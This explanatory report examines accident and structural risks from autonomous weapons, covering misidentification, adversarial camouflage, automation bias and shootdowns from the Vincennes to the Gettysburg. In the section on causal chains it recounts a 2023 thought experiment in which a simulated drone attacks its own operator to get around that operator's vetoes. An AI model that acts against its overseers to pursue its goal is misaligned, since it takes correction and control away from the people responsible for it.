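# Accident risk and structural risk from autonomous weapons

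## What separates an accident risk from a structural risk?

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces already have some, such as guns that automatically fire at incoming missiles, and several governments are developing more capable ones. Critics fear that such a weapon might attack something its users did not mean to attack. They also fear that it might do harm even when it attacks exactly what its users intended, because governments that own such weapons go to war more readily or lose control of a crisis sooner.

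An air-defense battery's software might classify a friendly jet returning home as an enemy missile, and the battery might fire on it, as American Patriot batteries did in the 2003 Iraq war. The jet's crew would die, though nobody at the battery or its manufacturer wanted this.

Now take a government in a border dispute with a weaker neighbour. Its generals expect an invasion to cost several hundred of their own soldiers, and the cabinet decides to keep negotiating. Ten years later the generals have a fleet of autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles and expect to lose machines and almost no soldiers, and the cabinet orders the attack. Every weapon hits what its users meant it to hit. People die on the other side in a war that the government would otherwise have avoided. (This case is an invention. Whether real governments behave this way is an empirical matter, and a disputed one.)

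The shootdown is an example of accident risk, the chance that a weapon causes harm by behaving in a way its users did not intend. The invented war is an example of structural risk, the chance that a technology causes harm by changing the incentives and pressures on states, even when it works as designed. People who write about these subjects usually add misuse risk, the chance that someone causes harm by deliberately using a weapon for an unlawful or malicious purpose. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) reports a warning about misuse from the UN human rights office, which said autonomous weapons could reach armed groups and criminal organisations.

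### Which weapons are autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflections. The weapon applies force when the measurements match a "target profile", a generalised description of, for example, one type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know beforehand exactly what the weapon will strike, or when, or where. A weapon can work this way without artificial intelligence, as a landmine does when it detects a footstep. The Israeli Harpy is a more elaborate example. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024)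 describes it as able to find and destroy radars whose locations its users did not know at launch.

Like an autonomous weapon, a remotely piloted drone has nobody on board, but a human operator chooses its targets from a distance. This difference matters more for some risks than others. Both kinds of weapon keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, so experience with piloted drones may help us judge whether autonomous weapons would make leaders more willing to use force. It is much less useful for estimating how often a machine that picks its own targets will pick wrongly. The two kinds of weapon are also harder to distinguish in practice than in theory. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that "human in the loop", which once meant hands-on remote control, increasingly describes a person who presses a button with little insight into what the machine is doing.

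An automated air defence system can be an autonomous weapon in one mode and not in another. In some modes it detects and classifies an incoming object and fires at it, while in others the computer only makes a recommendation and a crew member decides. The ICRC counts close-in weapon systems, the short-range defences against incoming missiles, as autonomous or as having autonomous modes, but excludes tools that only help a human decide. According to the ICRC, most current autonomous weapons work under favourable conditions. They fire at missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can call off the attack. Evidence about accidents in air defence may therefore not carry over to a drone that hunts vehicles in a town.

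On 4 September 2026, a UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which states negotiate on autonomous weapons, agreed on a working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair stressed the word "capable" and said that a system's purpose and primary function do not count. On a plain reading, the definition would cover a battery that can shoot down crewed aircraft automatically, even if its crew always kept it in manual mode. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari worries that the wording might even cover sensors that could feed data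 to such a weapon.

### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to all of these weapons and places three main duties on an attacker. Distinction means directing attacks at fighters and military objects and never at civilians. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps, before and during the attack, to spare civilians. The ICRC holds that these duties fall on people and cannot be transferred to a machine. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, so a commander has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. These duties do not cover every accident. They did not cover the one involving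 the friendly jet, for example, because its pilots were not civilians. They also do not cover the decision to go to war, which is governed by a separate body of law, so the government in the invented case could obey all of these rules throughout its war.

### The last step in a causal chain

The word "accident" came into this debate from computer science. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when their designers specify the wrong objective. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) recounts a military example that made the news in May 2023. A US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which a drone ordered to destroy missile sites attacked its own operator, because the operator's vetoes kept preventing it from destroying them. The air force explained the next day that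 this was only a thought experiment, but it is still a clear example of this kind of accident.

By 2019, it was common to divide the dangers of AI into only two categories, accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain, the system that misbehaved or the person who abused it. Policy then targets that step too, through guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. This overlooks earlier steps, where a government might have had more room to act.

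Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railways of 1914. The European powers planned to move their armies to the front by train, on timetables so interlocked that mobilisation had to be fast and total. A government that hesitated risked meeting an enemy already in position. On a prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, this pushed states that saw themselves as defenders into steps that looked like attack, and so helped to cause and widen the war. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the example shows clearly what a structural cause would be but is weaker evidence that one operated.

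Zwetsloot and Dafoe also give an example closer to weapons technology, in which no autonomous weapon fires a shot. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that some of its missiles and submarines would survive a first strike. If AI makes it easier to sift surveillance data and track those forces, a state that fears for its arsenal has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not claim to know how plausible this is.

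They separate the perspectives by asking whether a change in one person would greatly reduce the chance of harm. Someone who thinks in terms of accidents imagines a more careful or more competent engineer, and someone who thinks in terms of misuse imagines a malicious person with better motives or no access. Risk is structural when such a change would leave it about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on AI in general, defines structural harms in nearly the same way, as harms that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented.

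The invented war is still an example of structural risk, even though a more cautious prime minister would have avoided it. War would remain just as easy an option for the next cabinet, and for every other government that buys the same machines, so the chance of some such war over twenty years would hardly change. The counterfactual therefore has to concern the level of risk over many decisions, which is how Zwetsloot and Dafoe phrase it. If it were applied to a single event, nearly every war would count as somebody's personal failing.

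### Would the harm remain if the weapon worked perfectly?

For weapons, it is easier to answer a question about the machine than one about people. The question is whether the harm would still have occurred if the weapon had worked perfectly. A perfect air-defense battery would not have fired at the friendly jet, so that harm is an accident risk. The hypothetical war is a structural risk because perfect drones would still have fought it.

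Simmons-Edler and colleagues base their argument on this supposition. They assume, optimistically by their own account, that autonomous weapons will comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. They argue that even then, wars become easier to start, and that this effect gets worse as the weapons improve. They do not measure the effect, but their argument shows why the test is useful. If they are right, no improvement in the software will help.

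In this test, a weapon works "perfectly" if it attacks what its users want to attack and nothing else. Meeting its specification is not enough. A mine that explodes under a farmer's cart meets its specification, since something heavy pressed on it, but it fails by this standard.

The test also doesn't distinguish misuse from structural risk. If a militia sends an autonomous drone to kill a judge and the drone works perfectly, nobody would call the harm structural. To tell the two apart, one has to return to the question about agents and ask whether stopping this particular user would remove most of the danger. Sometimes the answer is unclear. A government that starts an aggressive war with faultless weapons is acting unlawfully, but it is also responding to an incentive that other governments share.

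### Objections to the categories

Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, is the best-known objection to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Krueger, an AI researcher, was writing about AI that might cause human extinction, but the point carries over to weapons. "Accident" suggests an unpredictable event, which excuses people who did not take the danger seriously enough even though it may have been obvious to them. As Krueger wrote in reply to a critic, "A known side-effect is not an accident". "Misuse" is also misleading because it suggests a villain who got what he wanted, whereas Krueger thinks the usual culprit is a somewhat selfish person who accepts a risk to everyone for a large private gain.

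Mines are a good case for checking the working test. A commander who lays them near a village knows that villagers will probably step on some. Under the test, those deaths count as accident risk because a perfect mine would have spared the villagers, but anyone in the village would find the word "accident" insulting.

Several readers disagreed with Krueger about what "accident" implies. John Wentworth said that in engineering, an accident usually comes from a painfully obvious risk that somebody failed to mitigate. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He added that "structural" is more forgiving because it suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but replied that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives are pushing them to be less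 careful. He said his main objection was to the dichotomy, the idea that every danger must be one or the other.

Much of this dispute goes away if the classification doesn't assign blame. "Accident risk" can mean that users did not want the outcome and leave open how badly they behaved. Lawyers already have a finer scale for blame, which a commenter described under Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). It runs from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect) and negligence (a chance one should have known about) to true accident, which nobody could have expected. The commander with the mines would be near the top of that scale, and the operator of the missile battery might be anywhere in the lower half, depending on what the army knew about its software.

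Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure primarily as a perspective for examining any risk, not as a separate category of risks. On that view it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger is structural. Clarke later added in the comments that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that labelling an event by what it "mostly" is adds confusion. Kilian goes further and argues that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He sorts causes into those that begin with social structures, those that begin with AI systems and those that run in feedback loops, but admits that it can be hard to tell which came first.

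Researchers who study industrial disasters would agree. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on the systems safety literature to argue that risk depends on how a whole system is put together, and that the view of failures as random is outdated. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. If so, the causes of the shootdown were in place long before the radar detected the jet.

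It seems right that accidents can have structural causes, but "structure" has two meanings here. In the literature on accidents, it means the organisation around the machine, including its routines, its chain of command and the pressure on a tired crew. Structural risk, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply it to international politics, concerns the pressures that states put on one another. An air force whose bad habits lead to a shootdown has an accident problem with organisational causes. It can work on those causes on its own, but it cannot by itself remove a rival's reason to strike first.

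The objections refute the idea that each event has one proper label, but the distinction holds up better as a guide to remedies. Whatever mixture of causes lay behind a harm, one can ask whether a better weapon or a better-trained crew would have prevented it. If so, testing and engineering are worth the money. If not, the remedy has to change what governments can gain by using the weapon, or what they fear from a rival who has it. The two kinds of risk also require different evidence. An inquiry can reconstruct a mistaken attack from the wreckage. A war that better weapons made more attractive looks like any other war, so showing that it was avoidable means arguing about what leaders would have done without those weapons.

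### Borderline cases

Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a hard case in which a self-driving Uber killed a woman in Arizona in early 2018. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected her in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive car would compare badly with competitors and fail to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. By the working test this is accident risk, since a perfect car would have stopped. But improving the vision system would not have addressed the pressures that led the engineers to switch off the braking.

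In the military case, the structural risk comes from a race between rivals. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would probably pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their machine speed put American forces at a disadvantage. Suppose the Pentagon then cuts testing short to catch up, and one of the new weapons destroys a bus. The passengers are victims of an accident in the sense used here, but the pressure to use an inadequately tested weapon is structural, because a country that tested patiently while its rivals did not would fall behind them in speed. Either more testing or an agreement between the rivals could have saved the passengers, and the agreement would have made it easier to take time for testing.

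The hardest case to classify is a mistake that starts a wider conflict. For example, an autonomous air defense battery might shoot down a rival's patrol aircraft during a tense week, and the rival might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate, causing the fighting to spread. A weapon that made no mistakes would have prevented all of this, so the sequence begins as an accident. But how far it goes depends on whether the rival's leaders believe they can safely wait for an explanation, which would be just as true if a nervous human pilot had fired the first shot.

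## How do autonomous weapons come to attack the wrong target?

When the radar of an American Patriot air-defense battery detects an object flying towards it, the radar has to be tracking something real and the software has to classify it correctly. In semi-automatic mode a crew member must then approve the launch, while in automatic mode the software launches unless someone intervenes. If anything has gone wrong by then, a person has to notice in time to stop the attack. A drone that hunts vehicles with a camera goes through much the same steps, but nobody may be watching at the last one.

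An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong target because of a false radar track. In Iraq in 2003, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and a Patriot unit launched an interceptor that hit an American F/A-18. According to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the system, the interceptor's seeker searched for a missile, found none and locked on to the jet. Faulty software can also cause errors when the radar signal is good. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, describes a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that tracked less precisely the longer it ran. In 1991 it failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Although the battery missed a real target rather than attacking a wrong one, the case shows how an error can stay hidden in a short test and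 grow during long operation.

### Conditions unlike the training data

Image classifiers learn from labelled examples and do best on pictures that resemble them. Engineers call the gap between training conditions and conditions of use "domain shift". Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured one such gap in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage and tested it on vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for locating vehicles and identifying their types, fell from 86.6 to 56.8. Most of the test pictures were close-ups of clearly visible vehicles, so the difficulty lay mainly in telling the types apart. The types included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, and on some battlefields confusing those two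 would mean confusing enemy and friend.

The same researchers then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs. This raised the score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of what the detector had lost, without harming its performance on ordinary pictures. The method depended on knowing which camouflage to expect. The test was also small, with 303 camouflaged pictures of seven vehicle types and one detector. All seven types were military, so the test did not measure how often the detector would mistake a civilian vehicle, such as a farm lorry, for a target.

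Results were more uneven on footage from a real war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran an off-the-shelf classifier on 289 vehicle images from three videos filmed in Ukraine. It identified the vehicle's category correctly 81% of the time in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third, a difference they attribute to video quality. They had not trained the classifier for this task, so a purpose-built one would probably do better. Still, a commander who knew only the average accuracy would not know that the classifier was wrong more often than right in one of the videos. Alblas and colleagues add that nobody can test every possible input, because the range of possible images is practically unlimited.

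Extra training can improve a target-recognition system's performance in one setting and reduce it in another. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) reports that training on civilian drone footage modestly improved the detection of military vehicles from the air but harmed detection from the ground. It leaves open how good "reasonable performance" has to be, since that depends heavily on the operation. Radar systems face similar difficulties. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists keeping false alarms low and coping with unfamiliar imaging conditions and electronic jamming among the demands they still have to meet.

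Software that follows hand-written rules can fail in the same way. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) describes eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The testers knew about the line but had not found out what the software would do there.

### Deception by an enemy

An enemy has good reason to create unfamiliar conditions. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) found that camouflage designed to defeat a detector in one place also worked in other places of the same kind, and in different weather and seasons. *ARMOR* (2026) tested a training method for protecting detectors of objects in aerial images against adversarial patches, which are patterns made to confuse a classifier. In simulated bad weather, the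 patches lowered an undefended detector's confidence from 0.47 to 0.23. The training method kept confidence above 0.70 with the patches, where the usual threshold for detection is 0.50.

Both of these attacks hide a target, but a weapon that overlooks a tank has not yet attacked anything it should have spared. To cause a mistaken attack, an enemy has to make a friendly or civilian object look like a target. Scharre distinguishes two ways of doing this, spoofing (sending false data) and behavioural hacking (exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour). For example, an enemy who knows that the Harpy dives at radars could switch on a radar beside a hospital. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) warns that someone could trigger false alarms in acoustic drone detectors by mimicking the sound of a drone.

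A weapon's own measure of confidence gives limited protection. Scharre describes an experiment in which neural networks were given images that people see as static or wavy lines, and classified them as animals or everyday objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A rule that allowed fire only above 95% confidence would not have blocked any of those errors.

### Rare enemies among many friends

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed how the Patriot performed in the invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

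If the system detects every real missile and mistakes a friendly sortie for a missile with probability *f*, it raises 9 true alarms and 41,000 × *f* false ones. The fraction of alarms that are false is then 41,000*f* / (41,000*f* + 9).

| Chance of a false alarm per friendly sortie | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
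| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% |

A system that is right about 99.9% of friendly flights can still raise mostly false alarms when enemy missiles are rare. Iraq launched nine missiles and the system raised 41 false alarms, so a crew that fired at every alarm would have been firing at its own side about four times out of five. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles, the same 41 false alarms would have made up about 4% of the total. The war in Iraq brought only light missile attacks, but the Defense Science Board noted that the largely automatic protocol, with operators who had learned to trust the software, was designed for heavy ones.

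Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this 18% rate unacceptable, but it corresponds to only one error in about 20,000 sorties. Even the rate per sortie overstates how error-prone the batteries were, because 60 of them were in the field and many could observe the same aircraft. The Board put the possible observations in the millions, which makes the error rate at most about one in a million per observation. This calculation is still a simplification because it treats errors as independent, whereas an aircraft with a broken transponder may look wrong to every battery it passes. In addition, the false track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 did not come from an aircraft.

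A second check helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first. In the 1-in-1,000 case, a check that caught nine in ten false alarms would cut them from 41 to about four. Friendly aircraft carry such a check, a coded radio system called identification friend or foe, but the Board found that it had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Scharre describes a better arrangement in C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at American bases. Its software marks a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and a person then confirms every target.

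### The person who is supposed to stop it

In semi-automatic mode, the crew should provide a second check on the machine's identification of a target. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, weakens that check. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, when a person follows a machine's wrong advice. A Patriot operator made an error of commission in 2003 by approving a launch at a British Tornado jet that the software had labelled an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

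Gaps in training and information explain this better than operator laziness does. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an army briefing acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that their skill at tracking everything else in the air had declined. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton recounts a British finding that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio. People who see only what the machine shows them have little basis for disagreeing with it, so adding such a person to the sequence hardly provides an independent check.

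Supervising an automatic mode is harder still. Hawley argues that automation turns operators into monitors, and that people are bad at monitoring. An American general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." When an alarm sounds, the crew first has to work out what is happening, and a ballistic missile leaves little time for that. In 2003 an officer ordered his launchers to ready status in case they were needed. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order amounted to an order to fire.

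Hawley concludes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system may be unreasonable to ask of anyone. He would still keep automatic modes, because a crew that distrusted its system during a mass missile attack could let real missiles through. Designers can sometimes allow more time to identify a target instead. Atherton cites a proposal by Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, that uncrewed machines should wait or move closer to confirm a threat, even at the risk of being destroyed. A Patriot battery cannot wait as long because it has a crew to protect.

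Jamming can remove the human override. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes weapons with "last mile" autonomy, some of which keep operating on their own if they lose contact with their operators. This is a sensible response to jamming, but it gives the enemy some influence over when the weapon acts without supervision. An enemy who is jamming the link may also be feeding the sensors false data.

### How much damage before someone intervenes?

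Scharre defines the operational risk of an autonomous weapon as the probability that it stops behaving as its user intends, combined with the damage it could do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. He calls this damage the weapon's damage potential, which grows with the power of the warhead, the number of shots on board, the speed of the engagements, the area the weapon can reach, and the time between the first error and the correction.

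Scharre compares weapons that attack radars and could all use the same seeker and software. The HARM, an American missile that an aircraft's crew fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes, so a faulty seeker has little chance to find a wrong target. If a HARM does go astray, its users can choose not to fire another. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has far longer to find a wrong target, but it can destroy only one. Scharre then imagines a reusable drone with several missiles. If a person had to approve every shot, the drone's potential for damage would stay close to the HARM's. Without that approval, the drone could repeat the same error until it ran out of missiles.

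Suppose a drone carries eight missiles and fires one at a wrong target every ten minutes. A supervisor who stops it after half an hour limits it to about three strikes. If the drone has lost its communications link, the supervisor can't stop it, and it could fire all eight. Fifty such drones with the same flaw, all out of contact, could make 400 strikes.

The most important step in Scharre's argument is that identical machines run identical software, so one flaw, or one trick that an enemy discovers, can affect all of them at once. Soldiers also make mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one. An autonomous weapon could therefore have a lower error rate than a human crew and still carry a larger risk of catastrophe.

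Soldiers who share a doctrine can also fail in the same way. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the system, and Hawley says that in both shootdowns they did what they had been trained to do. But the army and air force could still change the crews' behaviour within days. After the first shootdown, commanders kept the launchers on standby, and after the second, the air force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Nobody can change the behaviour of a fleet of autonomous weapons once it is in the air without communications.

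### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These technologies are both complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was ordinary and preventable, but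 Perrow argues that nobody could have listed in advance all the ways such faults might combine.

Scharre and Hawley both put the Patriot shootdowns in this class. The Tornado was shot down because the system misclassified it, the friend-or-foe system failed and the operator trusted the classification. It would probably have survived if any one of these failures had not happened. Software errors make such accidents harder to prevent completely. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing can reduce to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even after such testing, a program of 20 million lines, roughly the size of the F-35 fighter's, would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

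Research on high-reliability organisations is more hopeful. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe use the term for organisations that run dangerous operations in unpredictable conditions with few disasters, such as air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Their members stay wary, attend to small signs of trouble and catch errors early. On this view, much of the risk that Perrow attributes to the machine depends on the habits of the people around it. Hawley accepts that such organisations exist but does not count the army's Patriot units among them, because their training was short and relied on rote drills, and soldiers moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

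The navy is warier with similar technology in its Aegis system, which defends ships. Like the Patriot, Aegis can identify aircraft and missiles and fire at them without human input, but Kahn and colleagues found that the two services used these abilities very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and Hawley describes that mode as mostly all or nothing. An Aegis crew can separately switch on automatic identification, the removal of false tracks and automatic firing. Several qualified sailors work to identify each track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 navy training manual warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment might be malfunctioning and told them to get as many air units as possible on the contact.

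Aegis practice has not prevented every disaster. The same manual required crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, although Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft. Unlike the Patriot crew, who trusted a system that was wrong, the Vincennes crew misread correct information. These cases cannot settle the argument between Perrow and his critics, because warships did not operate under 41,000 friendly sorties in a month, and a handful of shootdowns is too few to work out comparable error rates.

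The two theories have different implications for design. If good organisation can make failures very rare, investing in crews and training makes sense. If some failures will happen anyway, the first priority is to limit the harm a single failure can do, which favours weapons with few shots, short flights and a working link to a person. An armed force can do both, but only limiting the harm protects it if its training is worse than it believed.

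Hawley and *Machine Failing* look for earlier causes in how armed forces buy and develop software. Hawley complains that the Pentagon fixes a system's requirements at the start and tests it with users near the end, when changing the design costs too much. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues for judging how well people and machines work together under uncertainty, not just how reliable the model is. A classifier's test score alone would not have revealed that a Patriot crew lacked its radio equipment.

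The army changed its practice after 2003. Its trainees now learn to question the system's classifications, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that the air force still had to authorise every Patriot launch. According to Atherton, the army's manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This rule protects an aircraft only if the software has already recognised it as one, and in 2003 the software labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

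## What does the record of mistaken attacks show?

Nearly all the well-documented cases involve air defence systems. When one of these systems destroys a friendly jet or an airliner, people quickly notice the loss, and governments usually hold an inquiry. Mistaken drone attacks on people and vehicles on the ground are much less well documented.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The ship's crew misinterpreted the data from its Aegis system and concluded that a fighter was descending towards them. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, which hit the airliner nine miles away.

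Aegis measured the airliner correctly, but its track numbering contributed to the confusion. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the Vincennes's crew knew the airliner as track 4474, while a nearby ship, the USS Sides, was tracking it under another number. The Aegis computer adopted the Sides's number for the airliner and gave 4474 to an American navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, his crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the navy jet. The captain of the Sides had judged the contact to be an airliner, but he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes had the better radar picture.

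The inquiry acknowledged mistakes on board, but the navy disciplined nobody. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff denied that the crew had been negligent and said Iran bore a heavy responsibility. They also announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the Aegis displays, which suggests that they thought the equipment was partly at fault.

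### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado happened to meet them as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

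The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but their training had taught them to engage early. Two coded radio checks might have warned them that the jet was friendly. The first relied on the Tornado's encrypted transponder, which had passed a test on the ground but then failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave the aircrew no warning. The second used a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery did not have the codes loaded, possibly because it had no direct link to its headquarters.

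Britain and the United States ran parallel investigations and shared information, but they emphasized different causes in their public findings. The British board listed eight contributory factors, starting with the Patriot's classification criteria and including faults in the Tornado and its route planning. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

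Commanders then put the launchers on standby as a safeguard but left the Patriot's computers in automatic mode. On 2 April, eleven days after the loss of the Tornado, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had falsely reported a ballistic missile, and the computer fired once an officer ordered the launchers to ready status.

That is Hawley's account, and Breaking Defense repeats it. Others describe more human involvement. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Atherton's Brookings article cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses in which an operator did not independently check the system's recommendation to fire before approving it. If Hawley is right,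 a machine fired at a target that nobody had decided to attack, whereas if the 2019 study is right, a person made the final decision, though badly.

Hawley's account deserves weight because he led much of the army's later research on these events, but outsiders cannot confirm it. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure", and its full report is classified. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight.

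### The gun at Lohatla, 2007

During an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa on 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon GDF-005, a computer-aimed anti-aircraft gun, fired out of control and hit soldiers near it, killing nine and wounding 14. Early press reports speculated about a software fault, but South African officials later attributed the accident to a mechanical failure.

The Lohatla accident often appears in lists of deaths caused by autonomous weapons. If the official explanation is correct, the gun had not selected a target, so better target recognition would not have prevented the deaths, and the case provides little evidence about how often machines choose wrong targets. The deaths still count as accident risk, because a gun that worked properly would not have caused them.

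### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

The most recent American case with a published investigation took place in the Red Sea, where warships were defending themselves against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The two crew members of the first jet ejected just before the missile reached it, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, yet for almost five minutes the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire. Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the navy's 152-page report.

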